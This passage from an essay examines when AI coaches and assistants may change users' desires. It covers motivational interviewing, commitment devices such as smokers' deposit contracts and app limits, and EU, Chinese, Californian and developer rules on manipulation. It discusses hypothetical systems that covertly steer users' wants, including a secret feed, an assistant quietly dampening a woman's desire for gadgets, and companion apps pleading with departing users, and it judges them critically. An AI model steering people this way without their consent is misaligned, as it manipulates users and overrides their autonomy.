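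Black and Forsberg accept these limits but think they are incomplete. A counsellor with no selfish motive can still be wrong about what is good for a client. In their example, a kind oncologist uses the method to steer a patient towards another round of chemotherapy that the patient has good reason to refuse. If the treatment would help and the patient still doesn't want it, compassion and respect for autonomy conflict, and the method doesn't specify which should take priority. They conclude that neither individual counsellors nor their institutions should decide alone which goals are acceptable.

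### What the limits mean for a company's chatbot

A strict reading of the rule against self-interest would forbid any company, and any private therapist who charges a fee, to offer motivational interviewing. Under a more workable reading, nobody should use the method to influence a decision if they gain from one particular answer. A therapist could then still use it, because she earns the same fee whether or not her client decides to stop drinking.

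On this reading, the coach may encourage a smoker to quit if the company that makes it charges him a single fee. If he pays by the month, the company earns more when he keeps trying and failing, so it should at least not reward the system for keeping him subscribed. The coach must also never use motivational interviewing to get him to renew, to buy the company's own nicotine gum or to let the company train its models on his conversations. Getting him to agree to the training would be very close to obtaining consent for research. An employer would break the rule outright by paying for a chatbot to help the underpaid care worker explore his mixed feelings about asking for a rise.

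Neutrality matters more for the assistant, whose makers want its users to crave less. There are good medical grounds for preferring that people don't smoke, but no comparable agreement that a woman should want fewer gadgets. If she is undecided, the assistant should explore both sides with her. It should do the same for the football fan who has never made up his mind about betting. It could tell him the odds and the cost, if he wants to know, and then let him weigh them. If the woman isn't ambivalent and has only asked which phone to buy, the assistant should compare the phones.

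Standard training could make this restraint harder. *Rolling With Resistance* (2026) warns that AI counsellors tuned on people's preferences can trade persistence with a goal for rapport. It gives the example of a bad counsellor who drops the subject as soon as a client objects and agrees that change is probably unnecessary. Giving up so quickly would be a fault in the coach but polite in the assistant, so a developer who trained both on the same scores would make the assistant too persistent.

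The automated coding that Ali and colleagues used could help check for bias. An outside tester could count how often a chatbot reflects change talk and sustain talk, and compare these counts with how much of each the user offered. A neutral chatbot should reflect the two in roughly the same proportion as the user offered them. If the makers intend the chatbot to favor change talk, as with the coach, they can tell the user: "I'll mostly pick up on your reasons for quitting. You can ask me to go through both sides."

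Motivational interviewing would also make it easier for the assistant to lead the woman to ask for help wanting fewer gadgets, because the assistant chooses which of her words to repeat. Before acting on such a request, the assistant should explore her reasons for liking gadgets as carefully as her reasons for wanting fewer, and then ask her again whether she wants the change.

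## Commitment devices as a form of consent

In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, but later asks it for fast food. If the assistant refuses, it overrides an adult's decision about what to eat, but if it places the order, her earlier instruction was pointless, because that instruction is only useful when she wants unhealthy food.

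The request rule doesn't settle this, since Alice made both requests herself, in plain words. Dworkin's definition of paternalism doesn't settle it either, because Alice consented in advance to the refusal she now objects to.

### Tying oneself to the mast

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, with orders to tie him tighter if he begs for release. When he begs, they tighten the ropes. This arrangement is easy to defend because Ulysses knows what the song will do to him, the danger ends once the ship has passed, and the sailors gain nothing by keeping him tied up. A diet has no such clear end, and a company that runs an app may gain a good deal from holding users to their commitments.

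The economist Thomas Schelling collected modern cases, including a Denver clinic where cocaine users could write a letter confessing their drug use and leave it with the staff, who would mail it if a drug test came back positive. A doctor might address his letter to the board that licensed him. Schelling also saw that people need this kind of help because a promise to oneself is hard to enforce. The person who made it can release himself from it.

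In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), Jon Elster defined binding oneself as making one decision now to make a later one more likely, by setting up some cause in the outside world. This definition includes Ulysses having himself tied to the mast but excludes a firm resolution to resist the Sirens. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster listed changing one's own preferences as one such device, along with removing options, adding penalties and creating delays.

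An AI system that changes a person's preferences does something different from one that only restricts their actions. The ropes that tied Ulysses to the mast left his desire to reach the Sirens intact, so he could still protest, and he was the same man once the crew untied him. If Circe had given him a drug that made him indifferent to music, he would have had no reason to protest, and untying him would not have restored his desire. Similarly, Alice can argue with an assistant that refuses to order her a burger. But if the assistant removes her appetite for burgers, or her worry about her health, it has partly shaped her later opinion of what it did.

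The earlier choice can also be the worse one, since someone with anorexia might make Alice's request in the same words. A choice made in advance deserves the most weight when the person made it calmly and knew what she would face.

### Smokers who risked their own money

*Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) describes a savings account that a bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao offered smokers as a commitment device. A client paid money into the account for six months, then took a urine test for nicotine. If he passed, he got all his money back without interest. If he failed or missed the test, the bank gave it to charity. The average client put in about 550 pesos (11 US dollars), roughly what he would have spent on cigarettes in that time.

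The researchers randomly assigned 2,000 smokers to receive this offer, a set of gruesome picture cards, or neither. Of the 781 who got the offer, 83 signed (11 per cent). Only 4 per cent signed when nobody came round each week to collect the deposits. In surprise tests after a year, with no deposits at stake, people who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group. Between 9 and 15 per cent of the control group passed, depending on how one counts people who didn't take the test.

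About two-thirds of the people who signed failed the six-month test and lost their deposits. The contract itself is also unlikely to explain the whole effect. The lowest estimate implies about 27 extra quitters among the 781 smokers offered the contract, but only 21 of the people who signed passed the test at one year. Either the offer encouraged some smokers who turned it down, which Giné and colleagues consider possible, or chance inflated the estimate. Karlan, a coauthor, was president of a website that offers commitment contracts.

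One woman who got her money back told interviewers that fear of losing it had helped her refuse free cigarettes from customers at the bar where she worked. She started smoking again soon after the first year and was smoking about 20 a day when they met her. The contract had restricted her behavior for a while, apparently without changing her desire to smoke.

Rewards attract far more people than deposits do. In *Randomized Trial of Four Financial-Incentive Programs for Smoking Cessation*, Halpern, French and colleagues (2015) assigned 2,538 people, all employees of the American pharmacy company CVS Caremark or their friends and relatives, to usual care or to one of four schemes worth about $800 to those who quit. The money was purely a reward in two of the schemes, while in the other two $150 of it was the smoker's own deposit.

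| | Reward | Deposit | Usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the scheme | 90.0% | 13.7% | n/a |
| Not smoking for six months, out of everyone assigned | 15.7% | 10.2% | 6.0% |

Deposits seem to have worked better than rewards for the few people who would accept them. Halpern and colleagues estimate that among people willing to join either kind of scheme, deposits raised the quit rate by 13.2 percentage points more than rewards did, with a plausible range of 3 to 23 points. Six months after the payments stopped, about half of the quitters in every group could no longer show they were abstinent, and only the reward schemes still had higher quit rates than usual care.

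Most smokers, including many who want to quit, decline to deposit their own money and risk losing it if they don't quit. A company that required deposits from all its users could not expect the results that volunteers get, and it would lose the consent that made the deposits defensible.

### Limits on phone use

People accept restraints more readily when these impose little burden and can be adjusted. For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults and gave a random 60 per cent of them a tool for setting daily time limits on their phone apps. The tool closed an app when the user reached its limit, and any change to a limit took effect only the next day. Over 12 weeks, use of social media, web browsers and YouTube fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent. Setting limits was optional, but 78 per cent set limits that constrained their use and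 kept them to the final weeks. About 4 per cent opted out permanently.

Delaying a change until the next day lets a person change her mind but makes it harder for her to give in to temptation. In the researchers' model, *u*(*x*) is the value she expects beforehand from *x* minutes on an app. When the time comes, she chooses as if those minutes were worth *u*(*x*) + γ*x*, where γ measures temptation. If she decides on Monday how long to use the app on Tuesday, Tuesday's γ doesn't affect her decision.

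Beforehand, a person expects a temptation of γ̃, which may be lower than the temptation she later feels. People in the control group did underestimate their future use, but only by about 4 per cent. Someone who expects no temptation (γ̃ = 0) sees no need for a limit.

A full-day delay may be more than most people need. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) explain in the policy brief *Digital addiction* that participants who reached a limit could also ask for extra time the same day. The study randomized whether they got it immediately, after 2, 5 or 20 minutes, or not at all. The researchers have not yet published that comparison. They note that people rarely use the limits built into Apple and Google phones, which can usually be overridden immediately. Their own surveys walked people through setting limits, which probably increased both the use of limits and their effect.

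One Sec, an app that makes people wait briefly before a tempting app opens, is a commitment device. David Grüning and colleagues (2023) followed 280 of its users for six weeks. The users gave up on about 36 per cent of their attempts to open the tempting app, and by the end they tried to open it 37 per cent less often than in the first week. The study had no control group, and One Sec's developer co-wrote it.

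If people do try less often, restricting what they do may gradually weaken their desire to do it. Allcott and his co-authors have better evidence for this from another part of their experiment, in which they paid people for three weeks to use the same apps less. Use fell by 56 minutes a day and was still 12 minutes lower in the second three-week period after the payments ended. Anyone who agrees to a restriction is therefore probably agreeing to some change in desire too, and the coach should tell a smoker this at the start.

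### Contracts that leave people worse off

People can also bind themselves too loosely. John's *When Commitment Fails* (2020) reports an experiment in which randomly selected low-income people in the Philippines could open an account that committed them to regular savings instalments. They chose their own plan and the penalty for breaking it. Average savings rose considerably, but 55 per cent of the clients defaulted and lost money. The sample was 913 households, according to a summary of the same title by IPA, the research non-profit that ran the study.

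John suggests that this happened because many clients chose penalties too small to keep them paying their instalments. Suppose a woman expects skipping an instalment to be worth 100 pesos to her when she is tempted, and sets a penalty of 150. If skipping turns out to be worth 200, she skips and pays the 150. She would have been better off with a larger penalty or with none. People who understood their own weakness well were more cautious about signing, but chose higher penalties when they did sign.

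This counts against treating a signature as proof that a contract is good for the signer. It doesn't show that someone else should have chosen the penalty, because a bank or an app could also choose badly, and might collect the money. A short trial without a penalty would let people find out how strong their temptation is before they agree to one.

### Psychiatric directives

Some people with bipolar disorder write instructions while they are well, asking doctors to treat them during a future episode even if they refuse at the time. Psychiatrists call these self-binding directives, or Ulysses contracts, and Dutch law has recognised them since 2008. When Tania Gergel and colleagues (2021) surveyed people with bipolar disorder in the UK, 82 per cent of the 565 who explained their views on such directives were in favour. Most supporters said their thinking becomes distorted when they are ill.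 The respondents were volunteers, so the figure may not hold for patients in general.

A doctor who acts on such a directive relies on both the earlier request and a finding that the patient can't currently make the decision. The assistant has only Alice's request. Wanting a burger doesn't show that she has lost the capacity to choose her dinner. If a craving counted as incapacity, soft paternalism would again permit almost any interference.

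The directives are still a useful model for designers in how specific they can be. A careful directive specifies the symptoms that bring it into force and the treatments the patient accepts and refuses, while Alice's instruction specified only "unhealthy foods".

### Vows that people can give back

Buddhists have long bound themselves to rules of conduct, usually without physical restraint. Lay people undertake the five precepts as rules of training, and many take them again whenever they visit a temple. On observance days, which follow the phases of the moon, some take eight precepts and also give up sex, entertainment, luxurious beds and eating after noon for a day and a night. In one discourse, the lay follower reflects that arahants live this way all their lives and that he will do the same for that day and night.

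Ordination can be temporary too. In Thailand many men become monks for a few weeks or for the three months of the rainy season, then go back to their jobs. Even a man who ordains for life may leave. The monastic code requires only that he declare, to someone who understands him, that he gives up the training. The declaration doesn't count if he makes it as a joke, while out of his mind or while overwhelmed by pain, and musing aloud about leaving doesn't count either. Nanda was still a monk when the Buddha sent for him, although he had told other monks that he was going to leave.

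A monk's vow works differently from Ulysses's orders. The sailors had to ignore everything Ulysses said, while the other monks must accept a monk's clear statement, made in a sound state of mind, that he is leaving. He is held by the need to say this plainly to another person, by his reasons for ordaining and, no doubt, by what his family will think. Family pressure can be heavy, so in many villages monks are less free to leave than the rules allow. But a community devoted to ending craving decided that it shouldn't hold a man who no longer wants to be there, and it is hard to see why an app should have more power to hold its users.

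### An agreement for the coach

Suppose the smoker who installed the coach buys most of his cigarettes late in the evening through a delivery app. On a calm Sunday morning, he and the coach could agree to this:

> For 14 days, the coach will block my delivery app from 8 p.m. to midnight. If I ask for it back, the coach will wait 20 minutes and ask me once whether I still want it. If I say yes, it will unblock the app for that night. I can end this agreement at any time, and the block will stop for good the next morning. I can refuse any exercise immediately.

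The user agrees only to the block, which restricts one act. The agreement doesn't cover the breathing exercises or anything else meant to weaken his craving, and the coach must stop these as soon as he refuses, whatever he said on Sunday. He can compare his evenings with and without the block and change his mind, but he can't make that comparison with a desire he has already lost.

The two-week term is a guess, but a short commitment suits people who don't yet know how strong their temptation is. Most of the Philippine smokers who committed themselves for six months failed.

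**The delay before release.** Allcott and his co-authors tested waits of up to twenty minutes before granting extra time, and many urges pass sooner. Nobody yet knows the best length. During the wait, the coach may show the smoker the reason he wrote down on Sunday, but it shouldn't argue, since a chatbot can out-argue most people. If he asks to end the whole agreement, it stays in force until morning, so that he is deciding about tomorrow and not about the next cigarette.

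Despite the agreement, the coach lifts the block immediately if he needs the delivery app for medicine or food, is in distress, or says that a doctor has advised him differently. It should take his word. He will sometimes lie and get a packet of cigarettes, but disbelieving a man who needs medicine could do far more harm. He can also delete the coach whenever he likes. If he was drunk or in despair when he made the agreement, it was never valid.

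The agreement expires after 14 days unless the user explicitly renews it. The coach should ask him to renew in the morning rather than right after a lapse, and should show him how often he asked to be released from the agreement and what he did next. If the coach's makers change its method or price, it needs a new agreement.

The agreement does not involve money. If he wants to add a deposit, he should try the block without one first. Any money he forfeits should go to a charity, because a company that kept it would profit from his failures.

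Some heavy smokers will wait out the 20 minutes, as a defender of steering may object. They can choose a longer wait next time, and a smoker who wants the delivery app blocked until morning, with only the emergency exceptions, can have that for a night or two. The coach shouldn't lengthen the wait on its own initiative, even when its records are good evidence that a longer wait would help.

### Alice's burger

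Alice's original instruction covers "any" future request, with no end date, no definition of unhealthy food and no way for her to cancel it. The assistant should have asked her about these when she gave the instruction. It might also have asked how much she was already eating, in case the instruction came from an eating disorder.

Suppose she settled on no fast-food deliveries for 14 days, with the same delays as the smoker. On the ninth evening she asks for a burger and chips. The assistant could answer: "You asked me to wait 20 minutes before ordering fast food. I'll check with you at 8.50. I can order something else now, or end the agreement from tomorrow morning." If she still wants the burger at 8.50, the assistant orders it without comment.

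If she says her doctor is worried about her weight loss, the assistant orders at once. If she says she is tired of being managed by a phone, it ends the agreement in the morning without asking her to reconsider. In the meantime she can ring the restaurant herself, since the assistant has only declined to help and doesn't control her money. If it did control her bank card, a 20-minute delay would be a much more serious restraint, and she should have to agree to that separately.

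She might instead have asked the assistant on the first day to help her stop wanting fast food, then told it on the ninth evening to leave her appetite alone. It would have to stop immediately. Her earlier request allowed it to start changing what she wants, but not to continue after she objected.

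## What laws and developers' rules allow

It isn't obvious which law the assistant would break if it kept trying to reduce Alice's appetite for burgers after she told it to stop. Legislators have mostly regulated influence that deceives people, harms them or makes them dependent, and reducing her appetite doesn't necessarily do any of these. Some of the rules that AI developers have published for their own models are stricter than the law.

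### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

The most detailed law is the European Union's AI Act. Article 5(1)(a) bans manipulative AI, but only when four conditions hold together:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially. The technique must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they would not otherwise have made.
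4. That decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The examples in the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* give the best idea of how regulators might apply the ban. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

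**Technique.** Subliminal techniques work without people noticing them. The Commission's examples include images shown too briefly to register and misdirection, which draws attention to some content so that people overlook the rest. The secret feed does something similar when it fills the top of the screen with posts that don't tempt the user. A technique is purposefully manipulative if it is designed to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice, or if it objectively aims to do so. One example is sending messages tailored to a person's weaknesses. Nobody has to intend the manipulation, because a system can learn such techniques from its training. According to *Recital 29*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the ban can also cover influence that people notice but can't resist. The companion apps' pleas to users who said goodbye could therefore qualify, even though users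 could see them.

**Distortion.** The European Commission says that an informed decision requires knowing the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect one's behaviour. The woman choosing a phone doesn't know that the assistant is trying to make her want less, so it arguably impairs her decision even though it compares the phones accurately. But under the Act, her fading desire for gadgets matters only if it changes her behaviour, such as whether she keeps her old phone.

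Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and it can build up over time. Regulators should consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are.

Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but the person's ability to make an informed decision need not be impaired, because these people may already find it harder to protect themselves. The Commission says loneliness doesn't count as such a situation but being over-indebted may, so the woman who can't stop shopping might gain this protection once her debts became serious enough. It also defines exploiting a vulnerability as using it in a harmful way, so a feed that used a gambler's weakness only to protect him would not legally be exploiting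 it.

### A lawful subliminal chatbot

One of the European Commission's examples is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to steer users towards a healthier lifestyle and away from habits such as smoking. This is very close to what defenders of steering want. The Commission considers the chatbot unlikely to cause significant harm, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary, unavoidable and "outweighed by the long-term benefits for users' health". The ban therefore doesn't cover the chatbot, even though users don't notice its influence.

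A game might instead use AI to work out which unpredictable rewards will keep each child playing. The Commission says such a game can damage children's sleep, health and schooling, and treats it as prohibited. Both systems bypass the user's judgement, but only the game is likely to do serious harm. The harm condition can therefore prohibit steering for engagement while leaving benevolent steering lawful.

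However, good intentions alone do not make a system lawful. The Commission also describes a chatbot that is meant to keep people healthy but exploits users' vulnerabilities and pushes some of them to exercise without rest or water. The ban applies if someone could foreseeably have a heart attack as a result. Developers may make a companion app more engaging as long as it is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence. An ordinary feed that makes someone want a pair of trainers is probably lawful too.

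The Commission's reasoning about smoking is also hard to extend to a desire for phones, since there is no comparable medical case against that desire. Steering people toward contentment can harm them, as it did the care worker who never sent his letter. If the assistant covertly talked thousands of low-paid workers out of asking for equal pay, a regulator could reasonably call the harm significant, and its developers could not defend themselves by saying they meant well.

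Consent gives a system firmer protection than harmlessness does. The Commission also gives the example of a system that uses subliminal techniques to help people learn a language. It is not manipulative if it operates transparently and users freely choose it, so its makers don't need to argue that it is harmless. The same applies to the coach if the smoker knows what its exercises are for, but the makers of the secret feed would have to make that argument.

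Under *Recital 29*, the bans should not affect lawful medical practices, such as psychological treatment of a mental disease, if practitioners follow the applicable law and medical standards, for example on explicit consent. This exception could cover a clinic that uses the coach to treat nicotine dependence. It doesn't cover the assistant, because wanting gadgets isn't a disease and the woman hasn't agreed to treatment.

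Authorities have been able to enforce these bans since August 2025. About a year after the Commission published its guidelines, nobody had announced any enforcement action, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 added bans on AI-generated intimate images made without consent and on child sexual abuse material, neither of which concerns steering.

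### Other European rules

The secret feed is more likely to break the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms, except small ones, to state the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. A platform that ranked posts by how strongly they tempt each user would have to say so. Few people read terms and conditions, so a company could comply and still leave most users unaware.

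Consumer law may matter more for the assistant. The European Commission notes that the EU's rules on unfair commercial practices do not require significant harm. Hiding the assistant's aim might count as a misleading omission if people would not have signed up had they known it. Since 2 August 2026, makers of AI systems that interact directly with people have also had transparency duties, according to the law firm VdA. Makers must tell users that they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious, but need not disclose which desires the AI is designed to encourage.

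For the coach, the question is whether it is a medical device. Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Reaching the last mile?* for a chatbot that supports people recovering from a stroke. Two designers drew up ten questions about how such a chatbot might behave, and four legal scholars checked their answers over three rounds. They concluded that the chatbot's intended purpose determines whether it is a medical device. Advising the general public to avoid smoking usually falls outside the medical device rules, but the same advice may fall under them if the makers offer it as treatment for a particular condition. A device that informs treatment decisions generally needs clinical evidence and outside review, and the AI Act then classes it as high-risk.

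The coach's makers could avoid these costs by calling it a wellness app, but that would make it harder for them to claim the allowance for medical treatment. The device rules would also not require them to show that the coach works, which would be unfortunate because trial results for such apps have been weak.

Marsfeldt and colleagues also offer six principles for telling a nudge from manipulation, with an example of each.

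| Principle | Nudge | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Asking whether to start hand exercises now or later | Warning that recovery will fail unless the patient starts now |
| Transparency | Explaining that the exercises are part of the rehab plan | Telling the patient to do them, without a reason |
| Truthfulness | Saying that answers help track recovery | Inventing a figure for how many patients never skip |
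| Proportionality | Saying that medication supports recovery | Promising that it will prevent another stroke |
| Vulnerability | Offering a shorter session to a tired patient | Telling patients that they are failing their families |
| The user's goals | Reminding a patient of the daily walk he chose as a goal | Ordering him out to meet a step count he never chose |

The researchers say the right-hand column leads to exclusion under the AI Act. That seems too strict, because a brusque order to go for a walk doesn't cause anyone significant harm. The principles are more useful as a standard of good design. The last principle is close to the request rule. The coach can follow it because the smoker has said he wants to quit, but the assistant can't because the woman never set a goal of wanting less.

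### Chinese and Californian rules on dependence

China regulates emotional dependence more directly. Five government departments issued its Interim Measures on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026 (Chen, 2026, *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*). According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, the draft covered products that offer emotional support, digital companionship or other human-like interaction. That scope might include the coach and the assistant, but not the feed.

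Under the draft, providers had to assess users' emotions and how dependent they were on the product, and intervene if they found extreme emotions or addiction (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). They also had to remind users to take breaks, and could not make it hard for them to leave an emotional companionship service. The last rule would seem to forbid the companion apps' manipulative farewells. The final rules may differ in detail.

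These duties are paternalistic because the provider must act whether or not the user wants help. They concern dependence on the chatbot itself, so they don't authorize the assistant to try to change a woman's love of gadgets. They also require companies to collect the kind of information about people's emotional weaknesses that a manipulative company would want.

A separate Chinese measure comes closer to regulating the aim of changing desires. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks have had to set up ethics committees since March 2026, and certain high-risk activities affecting human behaviour, emotions or health need expert review. A system built to reduce craving seems a likely candidate for such review.

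California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. Operators must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know are minors to take a break. An early version of the bill would have made operators take steps against unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep chatting, but legislators removed this requirement. The law therefore gives little help to adults who become dependent on a companion chatbot, and no help to adults whose desires a chatbot has changed.

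### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Two large developers have published documents describing how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, released in January 2026, rejects engagement as an aim. Anthropic wants people to return to Claude only as they would to a trusted person who is good for them, not out of compulsion. It asks Claude to consider users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate wishes, without being paternalistic or imposing its own idea of what is good for them.

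Anthropic's rules leave Claude some room to act without a request. Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, so Claude may write code for someone who doesn't want to learn programming. But if Claude can reasonably infer that a kind of dependence is bad for someone, it may take that into account. What a person would endorse may change over months of conversation, and Anthropic does not specify whether the earlier or later view should count.

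Anthropic is stricter about method and says Claude should not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's reason. It also writes that "something has likely gone wrong" if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing. The assistant's months of undisclosed questions would fail this test.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec include a principle headed "Don't have an agenda". Under this principle, a model should not steer users towards ends of its own, whether through manipulation, concealing relevant facts or selective emphasis. By this standard, a counselling chatbot that mostly repeats a smoker's reasons for quitting needs his agreement. OpenAI also wants its models to support people's relationships with others and not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance.

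Both developers let other companies build products on their models and give the models instructions. A company could probably tell Claude to encourage thrift, as long as it did not turn Claude against users' basic interests or have it manipulate them. Anthropic lets these companies keep their instructions confidential, so a user might not learn of this aim without asking, and even then perhaps not in full. The developers' rules are not laws. A company that dislikes them can use another model, and a model does not always behave as its developer intends.

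### The three cases compared

The table applies if the smoker has agreed to the coach's methods and the makers of the assistant and the feed have kept their aims secret.

| Rules | Coach | Assistant | Feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Lawful | Probably lawful unless it causes significant harm, such as lost pay | Probably lawful unless it causes significant harm |
| Other EU law | May be a medical device | Must say that it is an AI; hiding its aim may break consumer law | Breaks the duty to disclose how it ranks posts, unless the platform is small |
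| China | Probably covered if it offers emotional support; may need ethics review | Probably covered if it acts as a companion; may need ethics review | Outside the rules on human-like services; may need ethics review |
| California | Covered only if it can meet social needs | Covered only if it can meet social needs | Not covered |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Allowed | Hidden steering conflicts with both documents | Relevant only if it uses their models |

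None of these rules treats a change in someone's desires as an injury in itself. If the woman loses interest in gadgets but suffers no serious loss, a regulator has little to investigate, even if she would have refused the change beforehand. No law in the table requires a system to get her consent before weakening a particular desire, or its makers to check months later whether she is glad of the change.

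If the assistant relies on Alice's consent to use information about her health, EU data protection law lets her withdraw that consent. The assistant would then have to stop using the information to tailor what it tells her about food, but it could still tell her, as it tells everyone, that she would be happier if she wanted less.
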